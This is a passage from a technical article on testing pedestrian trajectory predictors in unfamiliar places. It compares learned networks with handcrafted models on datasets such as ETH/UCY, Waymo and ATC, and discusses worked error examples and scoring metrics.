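Suppose that everyone at a training site approaches the same point in a straight line at 1.3 metres per second. Over the next 4.8 seconds, 70% veer 30 degrees to the left and 30% go straight on, and all of them end up 6.24 metres from that point. Their past positions look alike, so a network can't tell the two groups apart.

With the forward direction first and the leftward direction second, the straight walkers end at (6.24, 0) and the others at (5.40, 3.12). These points are 3.23 metres apart. A network that returns one path and trains on squared error does best by predicting the average endpoint:

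$$0.7 \times (5.40,\, 3.12) + 0.3 \times (6.24,\, 0) = (5.65,\, 2.18)$$

This point lies 21 degrees to the left, where nobody walked. It is 0.97 metres from the endpoint of the 70% who veered and 2.26 metres from the endpoint of the 30% who went straight, so the mean final error is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 2.26, or about 1.4 metres. The constant velocity model is exactly right for the people who went straight and 3.23 metres off for the rest, so its mean final error is about 2.3 metres.

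At a second site, people approach in the same way but everyone goes straight on. The network still predicts the average from the first site.

| Mean final error | Learned predictor | Constant velocity model |
|---|---|---|
| Training site, 70% veer left | 1.4 m | 2.3 m |
| New site, everyone goes straight | 2.3 m | 0 m |

The two predictors would be equally accurate at a site where half the walkers veer left. The network is more accurate where the share is higher, and the handcrafted rule is more accurate where it is lower. An engineer who knew only the scores from the training site would choose the network for both places.

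Changing the loss does not solve the problem. A network trained on plain distance instead of squared distance would have the majority's endpoint as its best single forecast. The mean error would fall to 0.97 metres at the training site but rise to 3.23 metres at the new one. A network that made two forecasts could cover both endpoints, which would give it a best-of-two error of zero at both sites. But it would still give the left turn a probability of 70% at the new site, so a planner that relied on the more probable forecast would steer to avoid a place where the pedestrian would not be.

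### Other habits of the training data

Besides how people turn, a network can absorb how often people at the training site step off the kerb. Suppose that 20% of the people standing at the site's kerbs set off at 1.3 metres per second and the rest stay put. A network that trains on squared error and can't distinguish the two groups forecasts that everyone standing will move forward 1.25 metres in 4.8 seconds. At a bus stop where nobody sets off, that forecast is 1.25 metres too far for every person. At a busy crossing where most people set off, it is 5 metres too short for each person who does.

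The typical walking speed at the training site can also influence forecasts. When measured speeds are noisy, a network reduces its training error by pulling each one towards the average in the training data. If that average is 1.5 metres per second and the network gives it a weight of 20%, it will forecast 0.94 metres per second for someone walking at 0.8, which places them 67 cm too far ahead after 4.8 seconds. MoFlow also scales future movements to lie between −1 and 1, using the smallest and largest movements in the data, so the movements of anyone much faster than the people in the recordings fall outside the range the network learned to produce.

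Local traffic habits affect what pedestrians do at the kerb, even when they approach it in the same way. Where drivers usually stop for pedestrians, people may walk into the road without slowing down, and where drivers don't, people wait. A network trained in a city where drivers stop would make a car in a city where they don't brake for people who were going to wait anyway. The opposite transfer would be more dangerous, because the network would forecast that people will wait when they are about to step out.

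The format of the data also matters, because many networks depend on a fixed interval between positions and have no input for the frame rate. Gao and colleagues isolated this effect by training on basketball recordings with 5 and 2.5 positions per second and testing at one per second. With the same training and test data, the minADE was 1.87 metres without a frame-rate input and 1.18 metres with one, so the difference came from how the network handled time.

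Learned predictors can also depend on maps. *Snapshot* (2024) describes a pedestrian predictor that takes in the nearby map as a set of connected lines, and removing the map raises its FDE by about 20 cm. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) reports that another network, Muse-VAE, seems to rely almost entirely on the map and a person's last two positions. These tests measure how much the networks use a map, but not how they perform when a new city's map follows different conventions, such as leaving out pavement edges or drawing crossings as areas instead of lines. There is no reason to expect a network trained on only one convention to handle another correctly.

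### Schöller's test for an environmental prior

In 2019, Schöller and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which information networks use. They chose two networks that train reliably. One is a plain feed-forward network that takes in all eight positions at once and has two hidden layers, of 60 and 30 units, and about 3,600 parameters in total. The other, called RED, uses a recurrent encoder, which processes the positions in sequence. They trained both networks with squared error on four of the five ETH and UCY scenes and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every scene.

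The first experiment concerned what the team calls an environmental prior, meaning patterns of movement that come from a scene's layout. The networks received no map, but a network can learn to associate a range of coordinates with a direction of travel. The team trained three versions of each network. The first took in absolute positions. The second took in only the displacements between positions, which removes the link to a place. For the third, the team also rotated each training path by a random angle, which removes any preference for a compass direction.

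| ADE | Absolute positions | Displacements | Displacements, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, hotel scene | 1.59 m | 0.45 m | 0.30 m |
| Feed-forward, average of five scenes | 0.74 m | 0.44 m | 0.42 m |
| RED, hotel scene | 1.59 m | 0.45 m | 0.30 m |
| RED, average of five scenes | 0.79 m | 0.44 m | 0.41 m |

The hotel scene accounts for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the average improvement from using displacements, and for essentially all the further improvement from rotation. Plots of the recorded paths showed that people there mostly walk along the vertical axis of the coordinate system, whereas in the other four scenes they mostly walk along the horizontal axis. The networks had learned the horizontal pattern and applied it at the hotel, where it did not hold.

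The team held out 10% of the training data to check for overfitting and found none. This standard check did not reveal the problem because the held-out data came from the same scenes as the rest and had the same dominant direction.

Rotating a whole path changes its compass direction, but a left turn remains a left turn, so the network in the worked example would still forecast a veer to the left at the new site.

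Later work supports part of this finding. When Xu and colleagues gave SpecFlow only absolute positions, its minADE and minFDE on ETH and UCY were 0.19 and 0.31 metres. When they added relative positions and velocity, these fell to 0.15 and 0.22 metres. The figures come from a single training run and count only the best of 20 forecasts. SpecFlow and MoFlow both still use absolute positions, and Xu and colleagues did not test a version without them, so their result doesn't show whether some of the environmental prior remains.

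### The test of motion history

In their second experiment, Schöller and colleagues tested whether eight past positions are more useful than two. They first measured how strongly a small change in each past displacement alters the forecast. The latest displacement accounted for 68.2% of the total influence in the feed-forward network and 80.3% in RED, and the one before it for about 8% in both. In the feed-forward network, the other five accounted for between 3.8% and 6% each, with no steady decline from newer to older. The team took this as a sign that the older steps carry little useful information.

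They also found that the displacements were strongly correlated with one another (0.91 to 1.0). Finally, they retrained the networks with shorter and shorter histories. With only the latest displacement, the feed-forward network's ADE went from 0.42 to 0.41 metres and RED's from 0.41 to 0.40, which is within the ordinary variation between training runs. The team concluded that a long history does not help to predict pedestrians.

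Later evidence is mixed. The 2024 evaluation for urban driving limited the number of past positions because a car often detects a pedestrian only when they are close. Two networks, GATraj and SGNet, stopped improving after four positions, and Muse-VAE gained almost nothing beyond two. These results broadly agree with the 2019 finding, but a fourth network, PECNet, kept improving gradually as the history grew.

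Gao and colleagues found a much larger effect on nuScenes. When they gave Social-Transmotion, a predictor trained for that dataset, only two past positions, its ADE rose 57%, from 0.69 to 1.08 metres. Their own predictor's ADE rose 11%, from 0.66 to 0.73 metres. This does not directly contradict Schöller and colleagues, who retrained their networks for each history length. A network can do well with two positions if it was trained that way, but one trained on longer histories can still fail when given only two. An existing predictor trained on longer histories faces this problem whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

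Sensor noise is another reason to keep the history. A car's live tracks are noisier than the hand-marked ones in ETH and UCY. Extra past positions can help smooth them, as with the Kalman filter, even if they add no information about where the person intends to go.

### The test of neighbours

In the third experiment, Schöller and colleagues trained each network in three ways: with no information about other people, with the past positions of the 12 closest neighbours, and with those neighbours' true future positions. No real predictor could have the future positions, but they included them to show how much a network could gain from knowing exactly where its neighbours would go.

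| ADE, average of five scenes | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.42 m | 0.47 m | 0.44 m |
| RED | 0.41 m | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |

Adding information about neighbouring pedestrians increased the average error, and even their true future positions did not reduce it. In one case, the feed-forward network was given these positions and still predicted a path straight into people who were standing still. The team suggested that interactions may be too complex to predict, or may affect too few paths to change the average.

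The design of the experiment suggests a third possibility, that the networks may have failed to use information about neighbours that was in their input. They received neighbours as a plain list ordered by distance, with no interaction module to process it. When there were fewer than 12 neighbours, the team filled the gaps with zeros. The list gave positions relative to the pedestrian, so a zero also described someone standing exactly where the pedestrian was.

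Makansi and colleagues tested this with networks that do have interaction modules. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much an input improves accuracy, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. On ETH and UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, even the most influential neighbour contributed close to nothing. A random person inserted from another time or scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. Removing all neighbours from Trajectron++'s input changed its minADE on ETH and UCY from 0.30 to 0.31 metres, and left it unchanged on the other two datasets. This confirms the 2019 result for those networks and recordings, and poor handling of the neighbour list can't be the whole explanation.

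However, on basketball recordings, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s minADE by 36% and its minFDE by 69%. The interaction module could use information about neighbours when they affected motion often enough in the training data.

More recent results conflict with the finding for pedestrians as well. Removing attention between people raised SpecFlow's minFDE on ETH and UCY from 0.22 to 0.27 metres. This also removes part of the network, so the missing neighbours may not account for all of the increase. *Snapshot* reports that neighbours help, especially when the program selects them by collision risk instead of distance. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026), including neighbours reduces ADE from 1.35 to 1.02 metres and FDE from 2.94 to 2.03. Those figures come from JTA, a dataset of pedestrians in a virtual world,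 so the network may partly be learning how the simulation steers people around each other.

How much a network uses the movements of nearby people depends partly on its training data. Trajectron++ ignored neighbours after training on ordinary pedestrian recordings but used them after training on basketball data. A predictor trained where people rarely get in each other's way may still ignore neighbours in a crowded station, where they affect many more paths.

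## How to test a predictor on unfamiliar data

Held-out data from the training scenes did not show Schöller and colleagues that their networks had learned a direction of travel that was wrong for the hotel. A test for unfamiliar places needs data from elsewhere, and the tester has several decisions to make before computing any errors. They are easiest to get right in this order:

1. Name the shift that matters for the planned use.
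2. Bring the datasets to the same units, frame rate, history, prediction horizon and map format.
3. Choose which data to keep out of training.
4. Tune the handcrafted predictors as carefully as the network.
5. Score the forecasts in a way that suits their use.
6. Break the scores down by what people did.

A tester who skips a step still gets a number, but it may not measure what they think it does.

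### Name the shift

A company that wants to move a delivery robot from quiet streets to a railway station needs to know how crowds affect its predictor. A test on another country's motorways won't help. The tester should write down the expected change in conditions before testing, because two datasets usually differ in several ways at once.

*SCENARIOCHARACTERIZATION* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,000 scenarios from each of three driving datasets, Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan. A typical scenario has about 3 pedestrians in the first two and 21 in nuPlan. If a predictor trained on Waymo does badly on nuPlan, the cause could be the crowds, the streets or both. Scoring the nuPlan scenarios with few pedestrians separately would help distinguish these causes. If the error is still high in those scenarios, crowds can't be the whole explanation.

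### Make the data comparable

The most obvious mistakes come from comparing errors measured in different units. Weng's doctoral thesis, *A Layered Foundation for Reliable Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), reports that a network called AgentFormer has a minADE of 0.23 on ETH and UCY and 8.01 on the Stanford Drone Dataset. The first figure is in metres and the second is in pixels, so they can't be compared.

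Frame-rate mistakes are harder to notice. If a network trained on positions 0.4 seconds apart is given positions 0.1 seconds apart, it underestimates walking speeds by a factor of four. For someone walking at 1.3 metres per second, it predicts a position 1.56 metres ahead after 4.8 seconds, instead of 6.24. The mistake can be recognised because forecasts fall short in the direction of travel, in proportion to walking speed, and are correct for people who stand still.

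The prediction horizon also has to match. A 20-degree turn gives the constant velocity model a final error of 2.17 metres after 4.8 seconds but only 1.35 metres after 3 seconds, so a shorter test makes any predictor look better. Navarro, Duan and colleagues resample all three datasets to ten positions per second but leave the scenarios at their original lengths of 9.1, 11 and 6 seconds. Those lengths are adequate for describing scenarios, but comparing forecast errors would require cutting them to a common length. The length of the observed history has to match too, since a network trained on long histories can fail on short ones.

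If the new dataset has no map, the tester should also score the predictor without a map at the training site. Otherwise, errors caused by the missing map will look like errors caused by the new place. The tester should check the tracks for gaps too, because programs often fill them with straight lines. The constant velocity model predicts these lines perfectly, so they make it look more accurate than it is.

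Published results contain mistakes of this kind. When Weng re-evaluated seven networks, she found that one, View Vertically, had used a different frame rate for the ETH scene and a slightly different split of the hotel scene. The original figures for Trajectron++ were wrong because a data-snooping bug let the program use data it should not have had. She adds that choices researchers rarely document, such as how they smooth tracks or whether they keep scenes with only one person, can change results by as much as the differences between methods.

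### Choose what to hold out

Researchers cut long pedestrian tracks into overlapping windows of 20 positions. If they split these windows at random into training and test sets, nearly identical windows end up in both, and the test error will be close to the training error regardless of how the predictor would perform in other places.

Researchers using ETH and UCY usually leave a whole scene out of training, so that they can test the network in a place it hasn't seen. But Zara1 and Zara2 are recordings of the same street, so when one is the test scene, the network has already trained on the other. Training on one dataset, such as Argoverse 2, and testing on another, such as Waymo, is closer to a move to a new city, but it also changes the sensors and the data processing.

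A third option is to re-split one dataset so that the test set contains the scenes most extreme in some chosen property. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) does this with risk. It rates each road user in a Waymo scene on measures such as speed and time to collision, using the most dangerous value in the track. It then replaces that road user's recorded future with constant velocity along the lane, as if a distracted driver had failed to react, rates the scene again, and keeps the higher rating. A scene in which a driver braked early therefore rates as risky even though nothing dangerous happened. The riskiest scenes form the test set. The team also changed how they trained the predictors, which reduced collisions in the forecasts by an average of 10%.

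Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, turn this idea into a standard procedure. One function describes each scenario, for example with a risk score, and another uses the description to assign the scenario to a "seen" or an "unseen" set. Because all the scenarios come from one dataset, the sensors and the format stay the same. The team applied three such splits to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, always with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing:

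- The first test set has the most road users that, according to human annotators, do not affect the self-driving car. The program removes them before the test, which ideally should not change the forecast for the car.
- The second has the highest risk to the car, on a modified SafeShift score.
- The third has unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight roads with few crossings.

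The team trained four transformers and a small reference network that receives only the car's own past positions. The table shows how errors changed from the seen validation scenes to the unseen test scenes. Wayformer, a transformer with 15.1 million parameters, had the largest gains in accuracy over the reference network. A forecast counts as a collision if it comes within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path.

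| Test scenes | minFDE, reference | minFDE, Wayformer | minFDE, mean of all five | Collision rate, mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +1.2% | +0.9% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users removed | +12.3% | +21.3% | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High risk | +3.0% | +11.5% | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual layouts | −4.6% | +8.0% | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random split would have hidden all three problems. On the unusual layouts, the reference network's error fell, which suggests that movement there is easier to predict, yet every transformer's error rose. This is good evidence that the transformers' training did not carry over to those layouts. In the second row, the reference network's error rose by 12.3%, although removing other road users cannot affect a network that never takes them as input. Part of the transformers' increase must therefore have another cause, such as movement being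 harder to predict in busy scenes.

The reference network has a training set too, so its error can also rise because of the shift. The constant velocity model avoids this problem because it needs no training. Navarro and colleagues decided against using it as the reference because its low accuracy would make differences between the networks less informative. That is reasonable for ranking networks, but a tester who wants to know why an error rose should include the constant velocity model as well. The team also trained each network only once per split, so some smaller differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

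They summarise each network in two scores. Both start from the ratio $\rho$ of a reference error to the network's own error, so that higher is better, and average over the set of metrics $\mathcal{M}$:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sqrt{\rho^{(m)}_{\text{seen}}\;\rho^{(m)}_{\text{unseen}}}$$

The quality score compares a predictor with the small network, and the stability score compares it with itself when trained and tested on the random split. On the high-risk split, Wayformer's term for minFDE is 4.99 and its term for collisions is 0.87, so it is far more accurate than the small network but collides more often. Its overall quality score of 3.26 does not show the higher collision rate. Its minFDE rose by 11.5% from the seen scenes to the unseen ones, but its stability score of 1.03 suggests no loss. This is because the seen scenes were easier than a random selection,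 which offset the loss. Averaged over the three splits, the small network ranks last on quality but first on stability, because it had little accuracy to lose.

### Estimate the difficulty of a transfer

Testing every combination of training and test data takes a lot of computing. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) ask whether recordings alone can indicate which combinations will give poor predictions. They resampled 24 datasets to ten positions per second and trained a network to compress each road user's recent motion and surroundings into 32 numbers, and to reconstruct the past and forecast the future from those numbers. They then described each dataset by the mean and covariance of its numbers.

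To compare two datasets, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For a single number with a normal distribution in each dataset, the divergence of the test data from the training data is

$$D = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{test}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 + (\mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{train}})^2}{2\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

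where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the means are equal and the training data are three times as spread out as the test data, $D$ is 0.65. If the test data are three times as spread out, it is 2.90. Training on varied data and testing on narrow data should therefore go better than the reverse. The divergence for training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes is 358, against 36,602 in the other direction.

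To check the predictions, the team trained a reduced version of the QCNet network on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They measured the minADE of six forecasts over 3 seconds, the shortest fixed horizon among the datasets with official test splits. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the divergence ranked all the pairs in order of error. The ratio of average speeds alone had a correlation of 0.62. Three measures that do not depend on the direction of transfer, applied to the same 32 numbers, had correlations of 0.41 to 0.48.

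This makes the divergence useful for choosing training data or deciding which transfers to test first. It can't replace the test, because a rank correlation doesn't predict the error in metres. The five ETH and UCY scenes, which the team counted as separate datasets, are very different from nearly all the rest. About a third of the pairs combine one of these scenes with one of the other 19 datasets, so some of the correlation may reflect the difference between pedestrians and traffic. Developers of a social robot who are choosing between two squares would need to know how well the divergence works among pedestrian datasets alone.

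### Tune the handcrafted predictors

Even the constant velocity model requires choosing the interval over which to measure velocity. At ten positions per second, measuring over half a second instead of a single step reduces the effect of a 5 cm position error on the predicted end point from 2.45 metres to 53 cm. A tester who leaves the interval at one step may conclude that a network is better when its only advantage is that it smooths the input. In that case, the constant velocity model will do worse than the network even on people who stand still or walk steadily, where it should do best.

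Handcrafted predictors have parameters to fit, such as the noise values in a Kalman filter or the repulsion constants in a social force model. The tester should fit these on the same training data as the network, with a comparable amount of searching, and then freeze them. Fitting them at the test site would unfairly favour the handcrafted predictor, and choosing the network's training checkpoint by its error at the test site would unfairly favour the network.

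### Why best-of-20 scores mislead

Take a predictor that ignores everything except a person's current speed and direction. It returns 20 straight paths at that speed, spread evenly over 120 degrees and centred on the current direction. Neighbouring paths are 6.3 degrees apart, so anyone who walks straight within the fan is at most 3.2 degrees from one of them. At 1.3 metres per second for 4.8 seconds, the nearest end point is at most

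$$2 \times 6.24 \times \sin(1.58^\circ) = 0.34 \text{ metres}$$

from the person's true position. The minADE is at most 0.19 metres for these walkers. MoFlow averages 0.20 metres on ETH and UCY, although it also has to deal with people who turn and stop.

The fan is almost no use to a planner. If someone walks parallel to a kerb 1.5 metres to their left, eight of the 20 paths lead into the road. The fan is the same for every pedestrian walking along that kerb at that speed, so a car would have to brake for all of them or ignore the forecasts. Doubling the paths to 40 would halve the largest final error to 0.17 metres but add no information about where the person will go.

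Best-of-N error can also hide a shift between sites, because it ignores the probability given to each forecast. In the earlier example, a network made two forecasts, one to the left and one straight on. Its best-of-two error was zero at both sites, although its probabilities were badly wrong at the second.

*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* cites five papers that question best-of-K scores, but still uses these scores so that its results can be compared with those on standard datasets. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes an alternative, the area under the curve of minADE against K. This area doesn't depend on one choice of K, but each point on the curve is still based only on the best of K forecasts.

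### Score what the planner receives

The simplest remedy is to score only the predictor's most probable forecast, as *Snapshot* does. This treats a network and the constant velocity model equally. But it penalises a predictor that correctly assigns a 50% probability to each of two branches of a path, because the one forecast scored can be right for only half the walkers.

Likelihood takes the predicted probabilities into account. It is usually reported as the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. In the example, the network gave the left turn 70% and the straight path 30%. Its average score is 0.61 at the training site, where pedestrians take the two paths in those proportions, and 1.20 at the new site, where everyone goes straight. The best-of-two error is zero at both sites.

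Weng objects that likelihood gives no credit for a plausible path that nobody happened to take. This is true for one pedestrian, but over many pedestrians the best average score goes to the predictor whose probabilities match how often people take each path. Statisticians call such a score proper. In practice, likelihood is harder to apply to a predictor that outputs a list of paths, because a list has no probability density. The tester has to put a probability distribution around each path, and the score depends on how wide it is. The constant velocity model also needs a distribution around its predicted path, which the tester can fit to the model's errors at the training site.

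The energy score is proper too and needs only a set of forecasts. *Probabilistic Symmetry for Multi-Agent Dynamics* (2022) defines it for a forecast distribution $P$ and a true outcome $x$ as

$$ES(P, x) = E\lVert X - x \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\lVert X - X' \rVert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$. The first term is the average distance from the truth, and the second gives some credit for spread. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the score is just the error. The table applies three measures to the end points of the fan and of the constant velocity model, for someone walking at 1.3 metres per second.

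| | Fan, person goes straight | Constant velocity, person goes straight | Fan, person turns 20° | Constant velocity, person turns 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest forecast | 0.34 m | 0 m | 0.23 m | 2.17 m |
| Average forecast | 3.35 m | 0 m | 3.65 m | 2.17 m |
| Energy score | 1.20 m | 0 m | 1.49 m | 2.17 m |

At a site where 80% go straight and 20% turn, the fan has the lower error on the closest forecast, 0.32 metres against 0.43 for the constant velocity model. The constant velocity model has the better energy score, 0.43 against 1.26, where lower is better. Producing more forecasts can only improve a best-of-K score. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) explains that more samples make the energy score less noisy but don't change its expected value. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) reports both the energy score and the error of the most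 probable forecast, because a predictor can do well on one and badly on the other.

All these measures can still treat each person separately, and a planner has to deal with everyone at once. Suppose a predictor gives two joint forecasts for two pedestrians. The first is 0.1 metres off for one person and 1.5 metres off for the other, and the second is the other way round. Choosing the best forecast for each person separately gives a minADE of 0.1 metres, but neither joint forecast has an average error below 0.8. If $d^k_n$ is the average displacement error for person $n$ in joint forecast $k$, the two scores differ only in when the program takes the minimum:

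$$\text{minADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \min_k d^k_n \qquad\qquad \text{JADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} d^k_n$$

On ETH and UCY, Weng measured a minADE of 0.23 metres for AgentFormer and a joint average displacement error (JADE) of 0.38 metres. Joint scoring nearly doubled the final error, from 0.39 to 0.75 metres. The gap depends on how crowded the scene is. In the ETH scene, which averages 1.4 people per sequence, AgentFormer's error rises only from 0.45 to 0.48 metres, while in the university scene, which averages 25.7, it rises from 0.25 to 0.62 metres. A tester who moves from a quiet site to a busy one can therefore expect a worse joint score even if the forecasts for individuals are just as good.

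Collision rates show whether forecasts for different people are physically plausible together. Weng counts a collision when two people's centres come within 20 cm of each other in a forecast. She gives two rates, one for the joint forecast with the lowest JADE and one averaged over all 20 joint forecasts. Even the lower rate is 6.3% of pedestrians in AgentFormer's forecasts, compared with 0.5% in the recordings. Adding a joint error term to AgentFormer's training reduced this rate to 5.4% but raised the other from 14.8% to 15.9%. The thesis labels the two rates inconsistently, so it isn't clear which one improved.

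A low collision rate does not by itself show that a predictor is accurate. A predictor that forecasts no movement for anyone will never forecast a collision between people who start apart. In the ControlledShifts results, removing irrelevant road users reduced collisions by 22% but raised the final error by 21%.

Neither kind of score shows whether an error would change what the machine does. Suppose a pedestrian stops half a metre from the kerb. One forecast puts them a metre further along the pavement, and another puts them half a metre into the lane. Both have a final error of one metre, but only the second should make a car brake. A tester can check for such a change by running the planner once with the forecast and once with the recorded future, then comparing the two plans.

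Weng suggests three simpler measures for when no planner is available: the collision rate of the one to three most probable joint forecasts, the collision rate weighted by the forecasts' probabilities, and how often the most probable forecast is also the closest to what the pedestrians did. She also recommends reporting results for six forecasts or fewer as well as the usual 20. With 20 forecasts for each of ten pedestrians, there are about 10 trillion combinations, far more than a planner can evaluate.

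### Break the scores down

A change in the mix of behaviour can look like a failure of the predictor. The errors calculated earlier for people who turn 20 degrees or stop halfway give the constant velocity model an average ADE of 0.10 metres at a site where 5% turn, 5% stop and the rest walk steadily. At a site where 25% turn and 25% stop, the average is 0.52 metres. This is five times as high, although the model's error for each kind of movement is the same at both sites. Separate scores for people who stand, go straight, turn and stop would show this.

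The categories need explicit limits. *Branch-JEPA* counts a track as a stop if its end point is less than 2 metres from its start. With a 4.8-second horizon, that limit would count a frail pedestrian crossing the road at 0.4 metres per second as stopped. Some toolkits sort tracks by how badly a Kalman filter predicts them. This helps to find difficult scenes, but it is unfair for comparing a network with a handcrafted predictor because the "difficult" group consists of the cases in which the handcrafted one failed.

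Sorting people by what they did also hides false alarms. A predictor that forecasts a stop for everyone would do very well among people who stopped. The tester should therefore also check what fraction of the people predicted to stop, or to step into the road, did so.

Within each group, a few large errors may matter more than the average. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, count the pedestrians whose ADE exceeds 1 metre, a limit they chose themselves and do not present as a safety standard. At one German intersection, they gave a network extra information about approaching vehicles and crossing areas. The network's overall ADE fell by only 3%, from 0.190 to 0.184 metres, but the number of pedestrians with an ADE above the limit fell by a third.

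Extra training data can make a predictor more accurate in interactive scenes but slightly less accurate overall. Weng recorded people in virtual-reality headsets as they crossed simulated streets, and added the recordings to AgentFormer's training data. The network's displacement error fell by 10.7% on nuScenes scenes in which pedestrians and vehicles interact, but it did slightly worse on the full nuScenes test, where most movement is routine.

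## How the two kinds compare on pedestrians in unfamiliar places

Researchers still disagree about whether handcrafted or learned predictors are more accurate on pedestrians in a new place. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between sites. The rest comes from differences in how researchers prepared the data, how well they tuned the handcrafted predictors, and whether they scored one forecast or the best of 20. Unless noted otherwise, the predictors use the usual history of about 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's movement to forecast the usual 4.8 seconds or so that follow.

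### A new scene from the same datasets

Schöller and colleagues ran their diagnostic experiments because the result of an earlier comparison had surprised them. In 2019, they found that the constant velocity model had the lowest average error on ETH and UCY scenes left out of training. Among networks that make one forecast, RED and SR-LSTM came closest. SR-LSTM is a recurrent network that passes information between nearby pedestrians. The team also compared Social GAN with the version of the constant velocity model that makes a fan of 20 forecasts, scoring only the closest forecast from each. The table gives the ADE in metres.

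| Test scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM | Fan, best of 20 | Social GAN, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| University | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Most of the gap comes from one scene, the hotel, where people mostly walk in a different direction from those in the training scenes. RED's error there is 74% higher than the constant velocity model's. Over the other four scenes, the average error is 0.42 metres for the constant velocity model and 0.43 for RED, and the averages for the fan and Social GAN differ by less than a centimetre. The handcrafted rule therefore clearly won the 2019 comparison only at the hotel, where the training data biased the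 networks' predictions. Randomly rotating the training paths removed most of the gap.

The team copied SR-LSTM's scores from its original paper, so its test data may not exactly match theirs. They also kept tracks with as few as two future positions. Shorter forecasts have smaller errors, so all the scores they computed look better than those in papers that require the full 4.8 seconds.

### From Zurich to a Japanese mall

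Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2022), in *The Atlas Benchmark*, tested predictors further from their training data. They trained Trajectron++ and Social GAN on the ETH recordings and tested them on ATC, which was recorded in a crowded shopping mall in Japan, and THÖR, which shows people walking around a room with one or three obstacles. The handcrafted predictors were the constant velocity model, the social force model, and a predictive version of the social force model in which each pedestrian projects the others' movements forward and starts avoiding collisions early.

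The team set up the handcrafted predictors carefully. They measured velocity as a weighted average of past displacements, with about 58% on the latest, 30% on the one before it and 10% on the one before that. An optimiser fitted the parameters of the two force models to the first part of the ETH data. The program set each person's goal by extending their current velocity 40 steps ahead, so the force models had no information about where people were really going.

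| ADE, fitted or trained on ETH | Mall | Room, one obstacle | Room, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.50 m | 0.69 m | 0.87 m |
| Social force | 0.49 m | 0.58 m | 0.80 m |
| Predictive social force | 0.50 m | 0.62 m | 0.81 m |
| Trajectron++ | 0.55 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m |
| Social GAN | 0.79 m | 0.94 m | 1.08 m |

People in the mall mostly walk straight, even when it is crowded. Trajectron++'s error there is 10% higher than the constant velocity model's. Rudenko and colleagues attribute this to the networks predicting more varied movement than people made. In the two rooms, where people have to turn, Trajectron++ is 3% to 4% more accurate than the constant velocity model, but the social force model is even more accurate. These differences are small compared with the variation between test scenarios, which has a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.39 metres.

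All three places were unfamiliar to Trajectron++, yet it did better than the constant velocity model in two of them. In this test, how straight people walked mattered more than the place being new to the network. The mall result is weak evidence about Japanese walking habits, because the country, the building and the sensors all changed at once.

Handcrafted predictors with fitted parameters can also lose accuracy in a new place. When the team fitted the social force model to the mall and tested it in the room with one obstacle, its ADE was 0.67 metres, almost the same as the constant velocity model's. When they fitted it in the room itself, the error was 0.57 metres. Where nearly everyone walks straight, stronger forces do little to reduce the fitting error, so the optimiser tends to leave them weak, and the resulting model is of little use where people have to turn. The predictive version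 had an error of 0.58 metres in the room whether it was fitted there or in the mall.

The test put the networks at a disadvantage. They were trained only on the short ETH recordings, and a network trained on more varied data might have done better. Social GAN was also trained to produce a range of forecasts, but the team scored only one sample, which may explain why it did so much worse here than in the best-of-20 comparison.

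The team also simulated sensor noise by adding random errors to the observed positions. When the errors had a standard deviation of 20 cm or more, every predictor became considerably less accurate, but the handcrafted ones were still more accurate than the learned ones.

### How far ahead the forecast reaches

The same benchmark includes tests at four prediction horizons. The table shows each predictor's ADE divided by the constant velocity model's ADE over the same horizon, so a value below 1 means the predictor was more accurate.

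| | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mall, Trajectron++ | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Mall, social force | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Three obstacles, Trajectron++ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Three obstacles, social force | 1.45 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

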